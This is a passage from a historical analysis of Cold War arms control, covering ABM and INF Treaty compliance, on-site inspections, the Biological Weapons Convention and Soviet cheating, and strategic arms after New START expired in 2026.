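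The ABM Treaty fits Maurer's reading less easily. The United States had better radars and computers, so it should have wanted to keep competing in missile defence. Maurer's reading can accommodate this, since Congress was turning against the programme and the United States could at least get something in return through a treaty. Still, the treaty had no end date and barred whole categories of future weapons, including defences at sea and in space. That is a lot to give up for a short-term advantage, and it suggests that McNamara's argument had persuaded people in both governments. The strategists' theory probably shaped the treaty on defences, while competition shaped the agreement on offensive missiles.

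Maurer's reading also departs from Grieco's account of relative gains, which assumed that both sides see the same gap and that the one behind will object. In 1972 the two governments measured different things and made different forecasts. Washington looked at warheads and technology, and Moscow looked at launchers and missile size, so each could believe it was getting the better deal. Rivals can sign many agreements on this basis, but one side will turn out to be wrong, and its public will then feel cheated even if both sides have complied.

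Something like this happened in the United States. Smith had told reporters in Moscow that the talks implied a Soviet commitment not to build more of the missiles that worried Washington. When the SS-18 and SS-19 appeared, many Americans concluded that détente had been a trick. Weber asks in a note whether an agreement that rests on complementary rather than shared interests might help destroy the conditions that made it possible, and the Interim Agreement is a fair example.

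### Compliance and withdrawal

The clearest violation of the ABM Treaty was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, which American satellites found in the summer of 1983. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and to face outward, but this one stood far from the border it faced and pointed across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that an agreed statement exempted from the limit on powerful radars. American analysts did not believe the Soviet explanation, because the radar's design matched that of known early-warning radars.

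The Soviet Union is usually thought to have chosen the site to save money, because one radar inland covered a gap that would otherwise have needed two in the far north, where building on frozen ground is expensive. If so, it broke the treaty to save money on a permitted purpose, and was not preparing a national defence. The Reagan administration believed that it was preparing one. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, and in October 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. The radar never operated. Satellites had detected the breach long before it could do any military harm, but the Standing Consultative Commission had not been able to settle the dispute, which was resolved only under a new Soviet leadership.

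SALT II never became law. Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that he and then Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, still agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement. In 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine to stay within the limits. The Soviet Union also dismantled older submarines as it deployed new missiles, though it never made the cuts in its total that ratification would have required. Reagan renounced the limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. For about seven years, two hostile governments had mostly observed limits that neither was legally bound to keep. The ceilings were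 high, so both sides gave up little by complying, but each could plan knowing that the other's forces would not suddenly grow.

The ABM Treaty lasted longer and provides a better test of Jervis's idea. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and the balance of power moved sharply in America's favour, but the United States kept the treaty for another ten years. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, citing the danger of attack by smaller states such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work on a missile defence site in Alaska, which the treaty would have banned, began a few days later. Bush used the exit that both sides had agreed on, so the withdrawal was not defection.

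If the treaty had merely reflected the balance of power, we would not expect ten years of restraint after that balance changed. Weber had already argued, against Jervis, that détente included cooperation that went beyond short-term self-interest, and Adler cites Joseph Nye's suggestion that the superpowers had a mosaic of partial security regimes rather than a single one. The ABM Treaty is the best candidate for one of these partial regimes. But the United States had no defence in the 1990s that could have stopped a large Russian attack, so it was giving up something it did not yet have. It left the treaty once it wanted a smaller system that it thought it could build.

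Both countries kept cutting their deployed warheads for years after the withdrawal, although McNamara's argument might suggest a race in numbers. This was a weak test of his argument, because the American system had only a few dozen interceptors, too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia did abandon START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based MIRVs, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new kinds of nuclear weapon, including a glider meant to evade defences, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

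### Strategic arms since February 2026

The last successor to SALT was New START, signed in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

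Moscow had offered to keep the limits voluntarily for a year if Washington did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Best' Became the Enemy of the Good," 2026). By August, when the six months were up, the newspaper's source said the two governments were not discussing the matter and Russia saw no point in further proposals.

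Both countries can now upload, which means adding warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Uploading is quick because the missiles have MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva as saying that the United States has confirmed it is ready to upload and to convert some bombers back to nuclear use, though it has not announced an increase. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the US administration would be right to upload.

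However, a Pentagon strategy review will put less weight on the ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they can strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That requirement has been a major driver of arms races, so dropping it could remove the main argument for a larger strategic arsenal. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary responsible, said neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate". American strategists had reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet Union by 1972. But the review would also expand options for using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war, and in 2025 Trump ordered work on a nationwide missile shield, the kind of defence that the ABM Treaty existed to prevent.

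The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In their declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date and no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

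China's position resembles the Soviet one in 1964. A freeze would preserve its inferiority, and equal ceilings high enough for the United States and Russia to accept would hardly restrain it. If parity made SALT possible, China has a reason to wait until it is closer to parity. The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

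## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987

SALT I barely touched the missiles the superpowers already had. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles while officers from the other side watched. At the signing, Reagan said that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which is hard to explain if governments mainly care about relative gains.

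### The SS-20 and NATO's two tracks

For years the Soviet Union had aimed SS-4 and SS-5 missiles at Western Europe. They were inaccurate and carried one warhead each. They also burned liquid fuel, so they took a long time to prepare for launch, and NATO hoped to destroy them on the ground. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing them with the SS-20, which could deliver three separately targeted warheads over 5,000 km. The SS-20 was accurate, and its crews could hide it and move it quickly, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

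Western governments saw the missile as a new threat, but Soviet leaders may have given little thought to its political effects. Vitaly Kataev, a party official who dealt with the arms industry, later said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had approved it alone, under pressure from the factories and without expert advice. Savranskaya and Blanton cite his account in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* as an example of how the arms industry drove decisions.

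The United States had no similar missile in development and thought its existing forces were enough to deter an attack on Europe. It agreed to a response largely to calm its allies, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), an account by American officials who worked on the talks. In December 1979 NATO adopted a "dual-track" decision to seek an agreement to lower the number of such missiles while preparing to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from December 1983.

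The Soviet Union at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked the decision, but dropped that condition in July 1980. On 18 November 1981, shortly before formal talks opened, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles in Europe, while the American missiles had yet to arrive, and Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that the proposal's drafters expected a refusal. The Soviet Union proposed instead that each side keep 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, with British and French weapons counted on the Western side and no new American missiles in Europe.

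Most analysts believed that Moscow was waiting for protest movements in the five host countries to stop the deployment. The protests were large, but the governments went ahead. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and the two sides held no INF talks in 1984.

### What the Soviet Union conceded

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. By the summer of 1987 the Soviet Union had given up nearly all its earlier demands.

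| Issue | Earlier Soviet position | Later Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Europe | No new American missiles, while many Soviet ones stay | Some American cruise missiles may stay (autumn 1985); both sides remove all of theirs (January 1986) |
| British and French weapons | Count towards the Western total | Left out (October 1986) |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | A freeze at most (1985) | 100 warheads (October 1986); none (July 1987) |
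| On-site inspection | Refused | Accepted in principle (October 1986) and in detail (March–July 1987) |
| Link to strategic arms and missile defence | One package (October 1986) | A separate INF treaty (February 1987) |
| Missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km | A freeze (October 1986) | Elimination (April 1987, announced in July) |

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal at Reykjavik in October 1986, where they agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev made this part of a package that would also restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for a partly space-based missile defence. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package focused on "killing" SDI.

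By early 1987 Gorbachev was less afraid of SDI, partly because leading Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. On 25 February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to untie the package. He argued that Reagan was weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and had less than two years left in office. To get a strategic arms treaty with Reagan, Gorbachev would have to prove he was serious by first settling the easier question of intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and a large concession would soften the reaction in Europe. At the Politburo meeting the next day, Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he called this "a step backwards", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev announced the change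 on 28 February.

The concession that most angered the Soviet military concerned the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Russians called the Oka. The Soviets had tested it only to 400 km, below the proposed ban's 500 km threshold. In Moscow in April, Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on including it, and on the right of the United States to match whatever number of shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union kept, although the United States had none at the time. Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka, but he complained that the Americans kept extracting concessions.

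Gorbachev invited Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to the meeting only after they had finished discussing that subject, because Akhromeyev would have objected. Two days later Gorbachev described the talks to the Politburo as "good but empty" and apparently did not mention the concession, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot flew a small aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

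The generals had a weaker case than they claimed. Papers for a meeting of senior Soviet officials that October said the Oka could actually fly up to 600 km with a modification, and recommended not telling the Americans. The treaty's general rule defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, so the Oka would have been legal if the negotiators had not listed it by name.

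The last obstacle was 72 older Pershing IA missiles that belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. The United States refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had scrapped theirs, which resolved the issue without putting German missiles in the treaty.

### Unequal cuts to an equal zero

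The treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Neither side could own, produce or flight-test them. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The shorter-range missiles had to be gone within 18 months of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988, and the rest within three years. Both countries met the final deadline. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives these totals:

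| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, 500–1,000 km | 169 Pershing IA | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 |
| Ballistic, 1,000–5,500 km | 234 Pershing II | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5 |
| Cruise | 443 | 80 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The gap in warheads was even larger. The SS-20s alone could carry 1,962, while the American missiles carried one each.

Like the launcher ceilings in SALT I, these totals are a poor measure of which side gained more, and they exaggerate what the Soviet Union lost. Its missiles in this class could hit America's allies but no part of the United States except Alaska. American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, and Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought these missiles lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack,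 but the Soviets never believed them. The treaty removed this threat, and Soviet strategic missiles could still cover the targets in Europe and Asia that the SS-20s had covered.

Choosing zero also solved a political problem. The United States would sign only if both sides had the same limit, but the Soviet Union did not want to approve American missiles in Europe or give the United States a right to build new ones. Any equal limit above zero would have given the United States a right to some missiles. Under the Reykjavik formula, for instance, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s and the United States 100 single-warhead missiles. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders preferred to give up all their own missiles rather than accept American ones in a treaty. Senator Jackson's demand for equal limits had led to high ceilings in SALT II, but here the same principle helped bring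 the limit down to zero.

A limit of zero is also easier to check. Suppose each side may keep 33 mobile missiles and one side secretly has 63. If its rival has a 5 per cent chance of spotting any particular missile in a year, the rival will see about three, but it would have to identify 34 different missiles to prove a breach. If the limit is zero and one side hides 30 missiles, a single sighting would prove a breach, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). A ban also leaves no legal bases, training or test flights that could hide illegal ones.

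The drawback of a total ban is that a small hidden force is worth more when the other side has none. This mattered little in 1987 because each side had thousands of strategic warheads, so a few dozen hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance.

### How the inspections worked

On-site inspection had one recent precedent, the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which 35 states agreed to let small teams of officers inspect large military exercises. The teams carried out five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed the two superpowers more than 340 in its first full year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history. The United States set up a new agency for the work and expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

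The process began with the two sides exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and related sites, with locations, dimensions and photographs or diagrams where the treaty required them. The lists gave data as of 1 November 1987, and each side had to update its list when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. They sent the updates through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

Inspectors then checked the lists in person during baseline inspections in July and August 1988. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official history. The teams counted 7,681 items. An American team also measured one randomly chosen missile of each Soviet type so that later inspectors would know what to look for, and Soviet inspectors did the same with American missiles.

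Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American agency, took a team to see an SS-20 destroyed at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. Lajoie's *The INF Treaty* describes how the Soviet crew opened both ends of the canister so that his inspectors could measure the missile and confirm that it was an SS-20. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. After a base closed, inspectors returned and confirmed that the missiles and their support structures were gone. Each country inspected every site that the other declared closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*.

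A country could still bring missiles back to a closed base, so the treaty also allowed short-notice inspections. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last 24 hours. Each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Each used its full quota of 60 in the first three years.

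The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, needed constant monitoring because it had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the factory and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, though they could not go inside the factory. They X-rayed railcars to measure the missiles' second stages, which were 2.87 metres long in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in an SS-25. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing II rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, mainly for reciprocity.

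The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would operate the X-ray machine and store its data, and would not let them scan a railcar. The railcar sat in the American compound for more than a week. The Soviets then opened the canister for inspection, removed the railcar, and sent out two more without X-rays. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. The machine was running by the end of the month. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the only major exception to smooth monitoring at the two factories.

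When the Soviet Union converted former SS-20 bases for the SS-25, an SS-25 canister could have hidden an SS-20. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the fast neutrons given off by the nuclear material in their warheads. An SS-20, with three warheads, produced a different pattern from an SS-25, with one. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings of both types at Soviet bases. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet crew had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

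The neutron test let inspectors answer one question without dismantling a warhead, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI systems have no equivalent that can detect potential harm in advance.

By the time the inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued in 1988 that inspections were oversold and that the treaty relied on them for political reasons, because Reagan had spent years telling the public that earlier treaties could not be verified. The criticism is partly right. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, where a government would be unlikely to hide missiles, so finding a secret base still depended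 on satellites and spies. But the inspections did make cheating more expensive, because a cheat would have needed a separate, secret system of factories, depots and bases.

### Why Moscow agreed

One explanation is that NATO's deployment forced the Soviet Union to bargain. Bohlen and colleagues give the deployment much of the credit, along with several other factors. Without it, the United States would have had almost nothing to trade, and the Soviet proposals of the early 1980s would have left many SS-20s in place with no American missiles to match them. But the timing suggests that deployment was not enough. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet Union immediately walked out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making the Soviet government dig in. The important Soviet concessions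 came two or three years later, under a new leader.

Economic strain is a less convincing explanation for the terms of the treaty. Gorbachev did want to spend less on weapons, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country could not revive without shedding the burden of the arms race. But the economy was already struggling before 1985, and earlier leaders had not responded with concessions like these. The SS-20s were already built, and destroying the Okas was expensive. Gorbachev could expect large savings only if the treaty led to much wider cuts.

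Gorbachev did expect that, so his change of aims explains more. Long before he took office, Soviet military planners had begun to doubt that anyone could win a nuclear war in Europe. Their plans called for troops to advance 150 km a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that even 50 km would be impossible on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. The planners could not say so publicly, because party doctrine required victory.

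In 1985 Akhromeyev's staff drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The staff thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if the plan were accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and announced it in January 1986. Because the generals had proposed abolition themselves, they found it harder to oppose deep cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in the INF Treaty because he saw it as a first step towards a world without nuclear weapons and a partnership with the United States.

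Domestic politics affected the treaty's timing and helped it get through. Yakovlev's memorandum shows that the American electoral calendar influenced the decision to untie the package. Gorbachev hid the Oka concession from the military until it was too late to stop it, then removed the minister who opposed it. Reagan overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some missiles of this class with conventional warheads.

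The best explanation is probably a combination of the deployment, which gave the United States something to trade, and Gorbachev's new aims, which made him willing to give up so much for it. The General Staff's archives are still closed, so historians rely heavily on memoirs and interviews to learn what the military thought. But the dispute over the Oka is strong evidence that a different Soviet leader, facing the same missiles and the same economy, could have refused the treaty.

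Gorbachev's conduct also fits part of Jervis's idea of a security regime, since he gave up an advantage in the hope that the other side would later show restraint too. He had wanted a treaty halving strategic weapons before Reagan left office, but did not get one until 1991.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The treaty had no expiry date, but the balance of interests behind it changed. In 2005–07 senior Russian officials suggested that Russia might leave unless other countries also gave up the missiles the treaty banned. Russia and the United States then supported a proposal for a worldwide ban, but no such ban was adopted.

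In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, but it did not publicly give the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. Russia denied the charge, saying the missile's range did not exceed 500 km. The treaty defines a cruise missile's range as the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out, even if no test has gone that far. The Moscow Times (2018) published a proposal that Russia show the missile to American experts, because the size of its fuel tanks would help them judge its range.

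In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each test could look legal on its own. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile canister to foreign officers and gave the missile's range as 480 km. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range.

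Russia in turn accused the United States of violations, citing American drones and the rockets used as targets in American missile defence tests. It also said that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same type of launcher does on ships. According to Russia Matters, the United States replied that the land version could not do so without changes, including to its software. The complaint about the launchers was harder to dismiss than the other two because satellites cannot show what software a launcher uses.

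The inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle these disputes. An article by Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argues that evidence from inspectors would have made the Russian violation much harder to deny, and perhaps deterred it. But the old inspections covered the sites on the 1987 lists and one factory for ballistic missiles, so they would probably have missed a new cruise missile built elsewhere. Inspectors would have needed the right to visit suspicious sites Russia had not declared, which the treaty never gave them. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body for such disputes, met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving anything.

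In 2017 the United States tried a version of NATO's dual track, starting work on its own ground-launched missile while urging Russia to return to compliance. Congress considered authorising $58 million for the project. New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts* describes the policy from the perspective of the former American official who explained it to the Russian ambassador that November. The policy had less than a year to work before Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, whereas the original dual track took eight years to succeed and needed a change of leader in Moscow.

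China gave both countries another reason to lose interest in the treaty. It had never joined, and Blair and Schwartz estimate that about 95 per cent of its missiles would have been illegal if it had. Russia and the United States therefore each lost ground to China by complying. Trump said that it was "unacceptable" for the United States to comply if Russia and China did not. Snidal argues that outside competitors make two rivals readier to sign a deal, but they can have the opposite effect when the deal is a ban on weapons.

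Blair and Schwartz conclude that a ceiling, or a ban covering only nuclear missiles, might have lasted longer. Either would have been more flexible but much harder to check, because inspectors would have had to count mobile missiles or prove that a conventional missile had no nuclear version. Nelson and Anderson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, similarly attribute the treaty's end to changed circumstances as well as the Russian violation. Changed circumstances would explain why Russia wanted to leave, though it could have left openly with six months' notice.

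On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*. Russia did not accept that it had broken the treaty. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned, but in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium.

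## Two agreements that did not hold: the germ weapons ban and the 1973 pledge on nuclear war

The INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles and had inspectors verify it. Fifteen years earlier, the same two governments had agreed to abolish germ weapons without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built a germ weapons programme that the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest ever. In 1972 and 1973 the two governments also promised to avoid military confrontations and to consult at once if nuclear war threatened. Four months after the 1973 promise, the United States put its forces on nuclear alert in response to a Soviet letter. The same leaders made SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement in those years, so hostility alone cannot explain either failure.

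### Why Washington gave up germ weapons first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of germ weapons in war but not their manufacture. The Soviet Union joined in 1928, treated the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first, and went on developing them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The United States started its own programme during the Second World War. Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969, when he renounced all methods of biological warfare unconditionally, limited research to defence, and ordered a plan for disposing of the stocks.

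Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germ weapons, which act slowly and are hard to control, and the United States could already use nuclear weapons to retaliate against any attack. Germ weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so their spread would have favoured poorer states over the superpowers. Protests against American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also made a gesture of restraint attractive.

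If this assessment was right, the United States was better off without germ weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, so it was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This made it easy to give them up first. It also left Washington with little to trade for inspections and little reason to insist on them.

American officials were far more cautious about chemical weapons. Many states kept these to deter a chemical attack, and the Americans argued that such states would want reliable assurance that others had disarmed. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon, but it dropped this demand on 30 March 1971, according to the official history the U.S. Department of State published with the treaty text. By August the superpowers had submitted identical drafts. Britain had wanted the UN secretary-general to investigate alleged germ attacks, but the superpowers left this out. The General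 Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the council starts. The Soviet Union had a veto on the council, so it could block an investigation of itself. The convention also had no body like the Standing Consultative Commission, where parties could raise doubts in private.

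Even with inspectors, a breach would have been hard to prove. Article I bans any agent whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than naming particular microbes. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and the article does not prohibit research. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* adds that few pieces of equipment are suited only to hostile use. Unlike an analyst looking at a missile silo, an inspector who found a tank of bacteria would have had to find out what it was for.

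### The secret Soviet programme

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains that Soviet leaders decided to expand their programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. He considers several causes, including the threats Moscow perceived abroad, the way the Soviet state chose its weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering to the country "played the military card" because the armed forces could get them the money.

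Some people who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the convention gave the United States no good way to prove it was complying. Even honest governments need inspections, because without them other countries can't tell compliance from well-hidden cheating.

The programme's civilian arm, Biopreparat, presented itself as a pharmaceutical enterprise. Its former deputy chief, Alibek, in *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and lists the agriculture and health ministries and the Academy of Sciences among the institutions involved. American satellites could find the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was still under construction, but a laboratory fits inside an ordinary building, and a photograph of a research institute does not show what its staff are growing. The scientists' training, equipment and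 microbes also had peaceful uses, so purchases and publications revealed little. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top, which limited what any one defector could disclose.

The Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, about seventeen years after the signing, and gave the first detailed account from a senior insider. In the repeated game described earlier, with one round a year, a government that can hide its cheating for seventeen rounds does better by staying honest only if w^17 is at least 1/5, where w is the weight it gives to the next round. So w must be about 0.91 or more. The real incentive to cheat was probably stronger, because the game assumes that the victim retaliates by cheating too, but the United States had renounced germ weapons unconditionally and did not want them back.

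### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The news reached the West that October through a West German newspaper run by Soviet émigrés, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* (2017). When the US government asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some American scientists found the story plausible for years.

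In 1992 a team of scientists visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which ruled out meat as the main cause. Even so, a leak did not quite prove a breach, because the convention allows defensive work with the same microbe. No government took the case to the Security Council.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. That April he ordered an end to it, but his decree was "not obeyed", according to a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years without reaching the Russian military laboratories. In 2012, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily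 News) reported that Russia was still keeping outsiders away from three of these laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The programme's military files remain closed, so most of what historians know comes from scientists who worked in its civilian half.

### What the ban achieved

Defenders of the convention can point out that the United States kept it. Nixon had already ended the American programme by his own order, so the convention did not cause that decision. But a later president could have reversed the order fairly easily, and the convention made this much harder. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments certified that their departments had been in full compliance as of 26 December 1975. France, despite its doubts about the controls, banned germ weapons by law in June 1972.

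The convention also set a norm, and hardly any government now claims a right to own germ weapons. The Russian denials are some evidence of this norm, since officials who saw nothing wrong with the old programme could simply defend it. But a norm that discourages governments from admitting to germ weapons may do little to stop them from building such weapons, and the ban worked best on governments that did not want them anyway.

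The betrayal did not endanger the United States the way a secret lead in missiles might have, because American nuclear forces could still deter an attack. Jervis thought a state could bear this kind of exploitation. The people known to have died from the breach were Soviet citizens.

To strengthen the convention, members agreed in 1986 to exchange data on their permitted work, and in 1994 they set up a group to draft a binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no verification system. The United States argued that the draft's inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a laboratory's purpose may also learn what the country can defend itself against.

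### Promises of restraint

Three days after signing SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the "Basic Principles of Relations" between their countries. They promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and to "always exercise restraint", and agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with these aims (American Presidency Project, *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*, 1972). Taken literally, this was a promise to stop pursuing relative gains. But the statement did not define "unilateral advantage", and two governments competing for allies around the world were unlikely to agree on what counted as one.

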